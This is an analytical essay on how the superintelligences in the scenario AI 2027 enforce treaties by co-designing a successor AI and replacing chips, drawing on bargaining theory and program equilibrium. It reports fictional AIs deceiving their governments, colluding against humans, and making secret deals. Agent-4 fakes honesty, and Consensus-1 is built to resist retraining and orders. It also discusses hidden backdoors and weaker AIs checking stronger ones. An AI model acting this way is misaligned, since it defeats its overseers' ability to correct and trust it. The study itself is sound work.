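# Enforcing treaties between superintelligences by replacing chips and inspecting code

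## The two treaties in AI 2027 and the problem of binding a rival

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. If two rival countries each had one, the two systems might gain more from a deal than from a war, but each would have good reason to expect the other to cheat. In the story *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American and a Chinese superintelligence address this problem by designing a new AI together to enforce their treaty. They arrange for both countries to replace their computer chips with chips that can run only the new AI.

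*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, is a forecast written as a chronicle running from mid-2025 to the 2030s. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and his co-authors drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the "race" ending, which they found most plausible, and then a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control. They recommend neither, and the web edition carries a disclaimer that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a note of November 2025, they add that 2027 was only their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The treaties appear in the most speculative chapters, and the authors compare guessing the strategy of superintelligent AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The treaties are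 therefore best read as designs that some careful forecasters found believable, with gaps that a real designer would have to fill.

### The race ending

Both endings branch off in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on an AI named Agent-4 for its research, and its safety team has evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

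The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, has its own misaligned system, DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself given the chance, and the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Meanwhile, each persuades its own country to arm. By 2029 both countries have swarms of lethal drones and new missiles, and their governments agree to end the buildup.

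The AIs propose the central term of that agreement, which is that a successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and be programmed to want both America and China to flourish. The two superintelligences design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, under the motto "trust, but verify". While international monitors watch, America replaces all the chips that ran Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure.

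The chapter on the deal says little else about enforcement, and it doesn't explain how a monitor would recognize the right chip. AI 2027 discusses a country that defects halfway in a note attached to the race ending, described below. In that ending, the AIs have deceived both governments. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of its two parents, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

### The slowdown ending

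In this ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and builds a series of more transparent models, ending with Safer-4, a superintelligence that in the story has the goals its makers wanted. DeepCent-2 again lacks the goals its own makers wanted.

The humans try diplomacy first. In December 2027 they consider a pause in AI development, a joint research project and an international regulator, and both countries already have engineers working on technical means to enforce an agreement. They fail to agree because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes that the technical means can guarantee the other's honesty. At a summit in June 2028 the American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine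 how a neural network behaves. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, for the Chinese to run in their own datacenters. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans ask how long it has been in charge of security at those datacenters, implying that it could have tampered with the results.

In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 directly, without its masters' knowledge. The two agree to divide the resources of space according to power, with most going to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public treaty, a decoy to hide the real one, while Safer-4 reports everything to the White House. The same mechanism enforces both treaties, and AI 2027 describes it in more detail than it does the deal in the race ending.

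Consensus-1 reappears, now with enforcement of the treaty as its primary imperative, "taking precedence over any future orders or retraining attempts". Owners ordinarily change an AI's behavior by giving it new orders or retraining it, and this wording rules out both. That leaves wiping the machine and loading another AI, so the two superintelligences also design hardware that can run only Consensus-1. America and China replace their old chips and AIs under what AI 2027 calls standard international monitoring protocols.

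The AIs do not need to find every chip. AI 2027 argues that once a "supermajority" of the chips on each side run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war at home, because so much military and industrial power would be obliged to uphold the treaty. It gives no figure for the supermajority.

In August the chip factories convert to making "tamper-evident chips that can only run treaty-compliant AIs". This is looser than July's formula, which allowed one AI, and someone has to decide which AIs comply. Tamper-evident hardware also only reveals interference and doesn't prevent it. Each country upgrades its datacenters in steps, timed so that both finish together and neither gains by reneging partway. The work takes several months, and the two sides can begin with the most important chips so that defection soon becomes harmful to the side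 that defects. By October the new chips are a significant minority.

The slowdown ending does not name Consensus-1 again after July 2028. In its later chapters, an ever-evolving Safer-∞ advises the public, and in 2030 Chinese AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempts to suppress protests, which looks like proof that DeepCent-2 betrayed the Party. AI 2027 does not specify whether these systems run on the new chips under the treaty's terms or somehow survived the replacement.

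### A third design in place of proof

Neither AI proves its good faith by opening its own code in either account of the deal. DeepCent-2 confesses to Safer-4 that it is misaligned, in hints that it could later deny, and Safer-4 answers that its own training succeeded. Neither offers evidence, and the story's one request to look inside a system, the American request for DeepCent-2's weights, fails. The lack of proof may only reflect the shortness of the scene, but the mechanism chosen for the deal does not require either AI to be believed. AI 2027 says that the two do not trust each other and that both know this, but each knows the design of Consensus-1 because both helped to draw it up.

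This approach can be called joint construction. Rivals build a new agent under each other's observation and hand their resources to it, instead of having to prove what they are. The Chinese government therefore does not have to show its AI's weights to an enemy, and Safer-4 does not have to interpret a mind that has strong reasons to mislead it.

AI 2027 defends the idea in a note attached to its race ending, "Superintelligence-enabled coordination technology". Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. According to the note, whoever solves it for superintelligences also gains a new tool for diplomacy, because a method that can align an AI to a company's written specification can align it to a treaty instead. The note mentions two versions. The new AI might carry out a compromise between the parties' interests, which is roughly what the race ending promises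 the public, or it might always obey an agreed text, as in the slowdown ending. The two versions could act differently in a case the negotiators failed to foresee, because one AI would have to interpret the text and the other would have to weigh the parties' interests.

According to the note, designing such an AI is impossible today but would be easy once alignment is solved. The authors expect the replacement to be harder, since each side has to check that the other is really carrying it out. But they argue that a country that defects when the replacement is 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. A country that hides a few datacenters would have its own converted infrastructure searching for them.

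The note concludes from this that the process "eliminates the need for trust or goodwill on either side", which is too strong. Neither party has to trust the other's intentions, but both have to trust the joint design and the people or machines that count the chips. The note assumes that a co-designed AI could deserve that trust, because it treats alignment as solved.

### The commitment problem

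Two parties face a commitment problem when both would gain from a deal but each expects the other to break it once that benefits them. The simplest model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side either keeps the treaty or breaks it, and each outcome is worth from 0 points (worst) to 3 (best). In each cell below, side A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps the treaty | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
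| **A keeps the treaty** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaks it** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the treaty, A gets 3 points by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the treaty in both cases, and so does B, so they end with 1 point each when they could have had 2 each by complying. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its score from 2 to 3 by breaking the treaty while the other kept it.

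In international relations, the idea grew out of the study of war as bargaining. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when war is destructive and some peaceful division should leave both better off. He found two convincing answers: states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit themselves to a bargain they would both prefer. The dispute over DeepCent-2's weights is mostly an information problem. The commitment problem is harder to solve because, in Fearon's account, it arises even when states understand each other's motives perfectly, so two superintelligences with perfect models of each other's aims would still face it.

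He illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both would therefore benefit from agreeing to leave each other alone, but with no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise to do so. The threat of withholding future cooperation, which deters cheating in many repeated interactions, fails here because the one who is cheated may be dead. The same is true for an AI whose rival could destroy it or shut it down permanently.

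But if a side that broke the treaty alone got less than 2 points, mutual compliance would also be an equilibrium, and the sides would only need to coordinate on it. Fearon thinks two states could usually do so by talking. Schelling was less sure, and suggested that each side's fear of a surprise attack might increase the other's.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several versions of the problem involve a large, rapid shift in power. To illustrate his model, suppose two evenly matched states dispute something worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives both at least 0.4 is at least as good for them as war.

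If the side that strikes first wins 65% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to either side. No division of a prize worth 1 can give both sides 0.52, so at least one will always do better by attacking. In general, if striking first adds f to a state's chance of victory, being struck first subtracts f, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, no division is stable when 2f(1 − d) > d.

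The shift can also come with time. Suppose America's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 80%. After that, America can insist on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves China 0.36, less than the 0.4 it can expect by fighting now. Both would prefer a lasting promise of 0.45 for China to war, but America would have no reason to keep it after growing stronger. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a blog post on the same logic, explains that the rising state wishes it could give a guarantee and the declining state wishes it could accept one, but both know the guarantee will be worthless later. If the states are patient, the declining one does better by fighting now when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the chance of victory.

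Another difficulty is that chips are a source of power, so a side that gives some up is weaker in the next round of bargaining. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is also a source of power. They never fight as long as small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession changes those odds abruptly. In Powell's own variant, the change must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that is 25 percentage points. The model deals with concessions by one side, while the swap in the scenario is mutual, but it still gives some theoretical support to replacing the chips in small steps.

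Fearon doubts that surprise attack has often caused war in his extreme case, where one side would always want to attack. European leaders did not reason that way even in July 1914, when they held exaggerated views of the advantage of striking first, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of workable bargains and so aggravate other disputes. He finds more support for the idea that states go to war out of fear of decline, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

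Fear of decline also drives the slowdown ending. By December 2027, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power and AIs do all the research in both countries. China fears that the American lead will become insurmountable and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a nonfiction essay on LessWrong, similarly predicts that commitment problems in particular will create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

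### Verification, commitment and enforcement

A treaty between such rivals has to provide verification, commitment and enforcement. Verification means knowing what the other side does, commitment means being unable to change course, and enforcement means penalizing a breach. The payoff table shows why it is useful to distinguish the three, although people often use the words loosely.

Perfect verification alone does not change the payoffs in the table. A side that sees its rival keeping the treaty can still get 3 instead of 2 by breaking it, so inspection helps only if someone can act on what the inspectors find.

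Commitment removes the option of breaking the treaty. If both sides commit, each gets 2. If only one does, its rival can exploit it and leave it with 0. Each side therefore needs to avoid binding itself before its rival does, and to be able to verify that the rival is bound. This means verification must cover what the rival can still do as well as what it has already done.

Enforcement changes the payoffs by penalizing anyone who breaks the treaty. If the penalty is more than 1 point, keeping the treaty becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. But a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught, so if monitors detect half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2 points.

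The treaty in the slowdown ending has verification, commitment and enforcement. International monitors verify compliance by counting the chips. The parties are committed because the imperative outranks orders and retraining, and the chips accept no other AI. The converted machines enforce the treaty, since they would turn against a government that broke it. The race ending has monitors and a successor, Consensus-1, with built-in loyalties to both sides. Its penalty appears only in the authors' note, where a country that defects has to fight its own converted infrastructure. After the replacement, no rival is left to punish Consensus-1 itself.

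In both endings, commitment and enforcement depend on the same AI. If Consensus-1 contained a flaw, or a provision known to only one of its designers, the treaty would lose its binding force and its means of punishment at the same time. Monitors could still correctly report that every chip was running the agreed AI.

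## Building a successor together

In full joint construction, the rivals agree on a design for a new agent, build it while both watch, transfer their resources to it, and then either shut down or accept its authority.

A promise is weaker than jointly building a successor because a party that makes a promise keeps its old aims and the power to break its word. A party that helps build a successor loses that power because its resources already belong to the new agent by the time it regrets the treaty. A human arbitrator could also enforce the treaty, but would need enough force to overrule both parties, and each superintelligence would worry that the other could persuade or deceive a human. The successor is also an arbitrator, but the parties choose its goals and give it their own resources.

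The closest alternative is mutual inspection, in which each AI reads the other's code. A LessWrong discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, focuses on the difficulty of showing that the code an AI sends its rival is the code it is running now and will still be running later. One participant answers that an observer could attach a debugger to the processor, copy the memory and reconstruct the program from the copy. But the owner might have tampered with the debugger, or might load a different program once the inspectors leave. In joint construction, the observers start with an empty machine and follow the program from the design onto the chip, so they don't have to reconstruct it, though they still have to understand what they are installing.

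### Trading, merging and replacing

The idea goes back at least to SL4, an early mailing list on superintelligence. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs that want to cooperate are like two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side lacks information. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which arise because the people who run a company don't fully share its owners' interests.

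Dai thought two AIs could merge by building a third. Each AI has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the AI wants it. The third AI would maximize a weighted average of the two functions, and the original AIs would give it all their information and assets. They would need to check it only once, during construction, because it would keep the goal they gave it. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

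Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to adopt the same combined utility function. They would need a way to verify and enforce the change, such as a trusted third party. He pointed out that the process might stall when only two blocs were left, because no third party would remain. The two superintelligences in *AI 2027* are in this position, and they build a third party themselves.

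Tim Freeman, another early proponent of the idea on SL4, proposed a version that Dai later quoted. In it, an agent proves to a rival what its code is by letting a new agent, built while both of them watch, replace it. Each side could do this separately and the two would remain distinct, whereas Dai's version ends with a single AI.

Participants in later discussions made the logic precise with a small game. Two players face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Before they play, each may submit a program to a secure construction service, which builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. Each player may then transfer its resources to a machine, which will make that player's move. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if everyone has transferred to its machine and defects otherwise.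 If both transfer, each gets 2. A player that holds back or submits a different program faces a machine that defects, and can get at most 1. Neither can gain by deviating, even though neither has inspected the other's original code.

Staying out and defecting is also an equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on using the service. The larger limitation is that the game assumes the service exists, while real rivals would have to provide the secure construction themselves.

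Seven weeks after his first message, Dai (2008) pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into any AI that standard decision theory counts as rational, yet agree to merge into one it counts as irrational. Suppose two AIs each want as much of space as possible, and their goals are weighted 60% and 40% because one is stronger. A successor that maximizes the weighted average gives everything to the stronger parent, because each unit of space adds 0.6 to the average if it goes to that parent and only 0.4 if it goes to the other. The weaker parent would never accept that. It might accept a successor that draws lots and serves it with a probability of 40%, but an AI that strictly prefers a lottery to each of its possible results violates expected-utility theory. The parents could avoid this problem by drawing lots once to set the weights,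 before they build the successor. They could also agree on a treaty that fixes the shares, as Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do in the slowdown ending.

Dai returned to merging in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he predicted that AIs would coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. Others doubt this, including one participant in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* who thinks that cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself isn't trivial.

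In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers whether powers with advanced AI might unite by treaty. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for millions of years or more. *AI 2027* adds two specific rivals and a plan for the hardware.

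The claim that joint construction can do without trust depends on five premises:

1. Designers can reliably give an AI the aims they choose.
2. Both parties can check that the new AI has those aims.
3. Neither party can slip in a hidden advantage.
4. Nobody can change the aims later.
5. The AI applies the treaty acceptably in cases the text did not foresee.

### Giving the new AI its aims

Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if an AI can be aligned to a specification, it can also be aligned to a treaty. But by their own account of present training, developers can't yet confirm that a model is aligned to a specification. A company writes its specification and trains a model to follow it, but can't check whether the model has internalized it, only that the model seems to be complying so far. In their story, training rewards Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at tasks, and its trainers can verify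 honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 learns to look honest.

The AIs later do better than their makers because Agent-4 works out how its own network functions. It then builds Agent-5, rewriting much of the network as code that is readable but very long. In the story, this work takes about a month, with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed. Designers might be able to find and edit the goals of such a system.

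In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen Culp finds the month implausible. He puts the chance that Agent-4 aligns its successor well enough in that time at 7.4%, and the chance that it believes it has done so at 21.3%. He labels both figures as intuitions, and their decimals mean little. On his numbers, an Agent-4 that believed it had succeeded would be wrong at least 65% of the time. Two AIs could therefore sign a treaty and hand over their resources because both were mistaken about how well they understood alignment.

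*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the *AI 2027* team, describes what should happen instead of what might, and it allows far more time before superintelligence. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan has the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions under a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives only after a cautious decade of work on alignment and related problems.

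Culp also doubts that anyone could combine the values of two AIs. He thinks a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, so they are hard to extract and transplant. He gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this with its own values at over 99% accuracy, though he admits that it is unclear what such accuracy would mean.

This objection counts against Dai's weighted average, and against the successor in the race ending, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. It is weaker against an AI that enforces a written treaty, because each party only has to judge whether it wants the treaty's likely results. Dai similarly answered the doubters that AIs without explicit utility functions can still negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise. He also expected AIs that improve themselves to end up with explicit values, which are harder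 for others to manipulate and less likely to drift.

Even if alignment were a solved problem, a treaty would differ from a company's specification, because the company wants its specification to work, while each of a treaty's two authors would gain if it worked a little less well for the other. Both authors also need to know how to align a superintelligence. If only Safer-4 knew, DeepCent-2 would have to trust it at every step. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that aligning AIs to their developers doesn't by itself prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between those AIs. He thinks that leaving the problem to the AIs is unsafe and that their developers are better placed to solve it.

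### Whether a weaker AI can check a stronger one

Culp's strongest objection is that if Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent's AI, the weaker AI might not be able to tell whether the successor they are building is honest. He compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a middling price, which drives away the owners of good cars. DeepCent's AI would likewise demand better terms to make up for its uncertainty, and Agent-5 might refuse them.

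In the race ending of *AI 2027*, weaker AIs can read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it, and flag some of its lies. When humans ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated and gives needlessly confusing answers.

In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a weaker AI that does check a stronger one. Safer-3 is opaque to humans but transparent to Safer-2, which oversees it, and the company hopes to extend this chain indefinitely. The weaker AI succeeds because it helps design the stronger one and can require a design it understands. The gap between the rival AIs is also modest in this ending, with the American one speeding up research 200-fold in February 2028 and the Chinese one 150-fold.

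This suggests that Consensus-1 should be as transparent as the weaker party needs it to be, even if that makes it less capable. But it also has to be strong enough to enforce the treaty against future systems, and an AI simple enough for both sides to understand might be too weak to do that.

### Hidden advantages

A party that wants to cheat needs only one flaw that the other misses. Even readable code can hide such a flaw. *Constructability*, an essay on building AI out of plain code, cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write malicious software that looks innocent. Trained networks may be even harder to check, since cryptographers have designed backdoors for some of them that no feasible test can find.

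One reply is that each side could contribute parts of the new AI and check the other's parts independently. This would help, but it has demanding requirements. The weaker side needs computers and checking tools that its rival has never touched, which Beijing lacked when DeepCent-2 was running security at its datacenters. It must also be free to reject any part it doesn't understand. Finally, because two harmless parts can do harm in combination, the design has to divide cleanly, and a network trained as a single whole doesn't.

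Requiring the stronger side to supply proofs would help the weaker side, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and "this AI will uphold the treaty" is far from exact. Even a perfect proof about the design doesn't show that the machine in the datacenter matches that design. For ordinary software, cryptographic protocols let a customer confirm that a program came from verified source code. Two rivals could also build the program separately from the same source and compare the results bit by bit. To do the same for a trained network, they would have to agree on all the data and every random choice in training, then reproduce the whole run.

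### Keeping the aims fixed

Safety researchers usually worry about AIs that resist retraining. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a model that has learned to give its trainers whatever they reward could keep its real goals through further training. *AI 2027* treats this resistance as a danger in Agent-4, but the treaty depends on Consensus-1 having it. If the designers make a mistake, the resistance makes it harder to correct, as do chips that accept no other AI.

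If Consensus-1 isn't allowed to improve on its 2028 version, it may fall behind whatever people develop later, but if it can rewrite itself, the treaty has to survive every rewrite. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents keep their properties over time, which they call "tiling". Earlier work looked at agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system can't establish in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same system. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but *Understanding Trust* sketches only basic results for idealized agents that maximize expected utility, and these results are far from a guarantee about a working superintelligence.

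### Cases the treaty does not foresee

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in some circumstances. Practically all contracts are incomplete, and people rely on courts and renegotiation to fill the gaps. Consensus-1 would act as the court. Since its duty outranks later orders, the parties could renegotiate only if they had written a procedure for it into the treaty.

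In the slowdown ending, the public treaty is between America and China, but DeepCent-2 privately agrees that Safer-4 may overthrow the Chinese government and install a puppet state, in return for an extra few percent of space resources. It is unclear whether the new government would still be the "China" of the treaty, with the right to consent to amendments. It might be under a literal reading, but surely not under one based on the public treaty's purpose. Consensus-1 is also enforcing the secret treaty, which has a different purpose.

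The parties could tell the successor to weigh their interests in cases the treaty's text doesn't cover. It would then need an accurate model of what each of them wants, which raises Culp's objection about extracting values again. Having the successor read the text literally would avoid this problem, but it would favor whichever side can better predict where the text will fail. A stronger AI could propose wording that looks neutral but favors it in cases its rival hasn't thought of. Inspecting the code wouldn't reveal this, because the successor would be doing exactly what both sides had asked.

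### A lottery instead of a successor

Since he expects building a successor to be so difficult, Culp suggests that two AIs might prefer to draw lots, with the loser deleted. The weaker AI has something to bargain with because it could still do great damage, for instance by getting China to bomb American datacenters. His illustrative figures are these:

| | Open conflict | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-5 takes control** | 40% | 80% |
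| **DeepCent's AI takes control** | 10% | 20% |
| **Both are destroyed** | 50% | 0% |

The lottery doubles each side's chances and keeps the ratio between them at four to one. But any draw that gives Agent-5 a 40% to 90% chance leaves both sides at least as well off as a conflict would, so they would still have to bargain over the odds.

Drawing lots fairly is easy. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal them, and the sum determines the winner. But the loser has to accept deletion. If DeepCent's AI loses and complies, it has no chance of control, whereas it would have a 10% chance if it fought. Agent-5 would have a 40% chance if it fought after losing. Either would therefore break the agreement after losing, and since both can foresee this, neither has reason to enter the draw. Culp recognizes the problem. The contract needs an enforcer stronger than both AIs, and none exists.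 Deletion also requires finding every hidden copy of the loser.

The two AIs could build the enforcer together. It would draw a number and destroy one of them, and it wouldn't have to interpret a treaty for centuries, so its aims would be simpler to specify and check. But it would need power over both AIs at the moment of the draw, and giving it that power poses the same problem of handing over resources as Consensus-1.

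Culp's figures also let us calculate how much DeepCent's AI could distrust a joint successor and still accept it. Suppose the successor gives 80% of the world's resources to Agent-5 and 20% to DeepCent's AI instead of drawing lots, and that each AI cares only about its expected share. If DeepCent's AI assigns probability *q* to Agent-5 having rigged the successor to leave it nothing, the deal is worth (1 − *q*) × 20% to it, compared with 10% from conflict. It should accept as long as *q* is below one half. Agent-5 could offer it up to 60% before preferring to fight, and DeepCent's AI should accept that offer unless it thinks cheating is more than 83% likely.

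A generous offer is weak evidence that Agent-5 is honest, though, because an Agent-5 that has rigged the successor can promise 60% and never deliver it, whereas an honest one must give up whatever it concedes. The more DeepCent's AI demands as compensation for its doubts, the more likely it is that an Agent-5 that agrees is cheating. The same adverse selection occurs in the market for used cars.

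*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, Agent-4 and a Chinese AI, Deep-2, face an American AI, Elara-3, and the three design a Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms-control treaty and a secret division of space. They are fairly certain that it has the aims they intended, but "not entirely confident", because alignment is difficult. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had earlier put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and the deal promises them a combined 75% of space. By the same arithmetic, they should accept the deal if they think Consensus-1 is more than about 13% likely to honor it.

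Most world leaders in that scenario believe the treaty is far narrower than it is, and the AIs that advise them can easily deceive them. The leaders accept Consensus-1 partly because they see few alternatives to war. Many of their governments later fall.

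## Program equilibrium: cooperating with a rival whose code can be read

With joint construction, two rivals don't have to prove to each other what kind of AI they already are. Alternatively, each could read the other's code before deciding whether to keep the treaty. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s and found that programs that can read each other can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with no arbitrator and no reputation at stake.

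In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport reached the same conclusion on weaker grounds. He reasoned that two fully rational players who know each other to be rational will make the same choice, so each should cooperate and expect the other to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter later argued that the players only need to know that they have similar minds, a claim that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call controversial in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Players who can read each other's code don't have to assume similarity, because they can work out what the other will do.

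### The program game

Any two-player game, such as the treaty game described earlier, can be turned into a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other player's program and outputs an action. If player 1 submits the program p and player 2 submits q, player 1's action is p(q), the output of p when given the text of q, and player 2's action is q(p). The players get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those two actions.

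A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same. If U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) are the players' payoffs when player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, then (p, q) is an equilibrium when U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions.

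R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program for this setting that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise. To make the comparison, the program needs a copy of its own text, which it can produce by a standard technique called quining. Moshe Tennenholtz used the same program in 2004 when he defined program equilibrium.

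The treaty game has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both players submit the identity program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits something else, the texts no longer match, so player 2's program defects, and player 1 gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Any change of program therefore lowers player 1's payoff by at least 1. The same holds for player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

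In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to defection gains a point because the other player's action stays the same. In the program game, switching changes the text that the other program reads, and therefore what that program does. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by cooperating with a program that ignores what it reads.

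The identity program is fragile. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy is enough to stop the two copies from cooperating. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips, so the programs would still do the same thing in every situation. But their texts would differ, so both would defect and each player would get 1. Two versions in different programming languages would also defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

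American and Chinese companies would not produce identical superintelligences by accident, so their AIs could use the identity program only if they agreed on one text and both installed it. That is already a form of joint construction. The game with a secure construction service, described earlier, works for the same reason.

### Which deals a program equilibrium can support

The same comparison of texts can support many deals besides equal cooperation. The players agree on a program for each player. Each program checks whether the other is the agreed one. If it is, the program carries out its part of the deal. Otherwise, it takes the action that most limits the other player's payoff. The best payoff a player can still get against this punishment is called its minimax value. In the treaty game this value is 1, because the punisher defects and the best reply is to defect as well.

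Tennenholtz proved that this method covers every deal a player could reasonably accept. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a version of the theorem for programs that always finish running. In it, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible, meaning that some combination of the players' strategies produces it, and it gives each player at least its minimax value. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that was well known in the field before anyone published it.

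For example, player 1 could agree to always cooperate while player 2 defects 40% of the time. Player 1 would average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and player 2 would average 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Both players prefer this to the 1 point each would get after a breach, so a pair of programs can sustain this unequal deal just as well as an equal one.

The theory therefore doesn't determine which deal Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 would reach. They would still have to bargain over how to divide space, and reading each other's code would only let them bind themselves to the result. If they failed to agree and each submitted the program for its preferred division, the texts wouldn't match and both programs would carry out the punishment.

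### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Vladimir Slepnev devised one in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues named it FairBot. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

The proofs start from the Peano axioms, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are enough because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a claim about what a program does becomes a claim about numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when the opponent will too.

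FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate, and it cooperates with one that always cooperates, because that proof is easy to find. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches would seem bound to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% expected defection.

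The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. □P means "the axioms prove P". By the theorem, if the axioms prove "□P implies P", then they also prove P.

So the axioms can prove "□P implies P" only for statements they already prove. This is why an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving its successor, as described earlier. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture. If the axioms could prove that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, they would also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

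Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation between two FairBots as follows. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the code of the first FairBot, □B implies A. By the code of the second, □A implies B.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed to prove A and to prove B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
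3. Putting these together, □(A and B) implies "A and B". Each step used only the programs' code and basic logic, so the axioms can prove this implication.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

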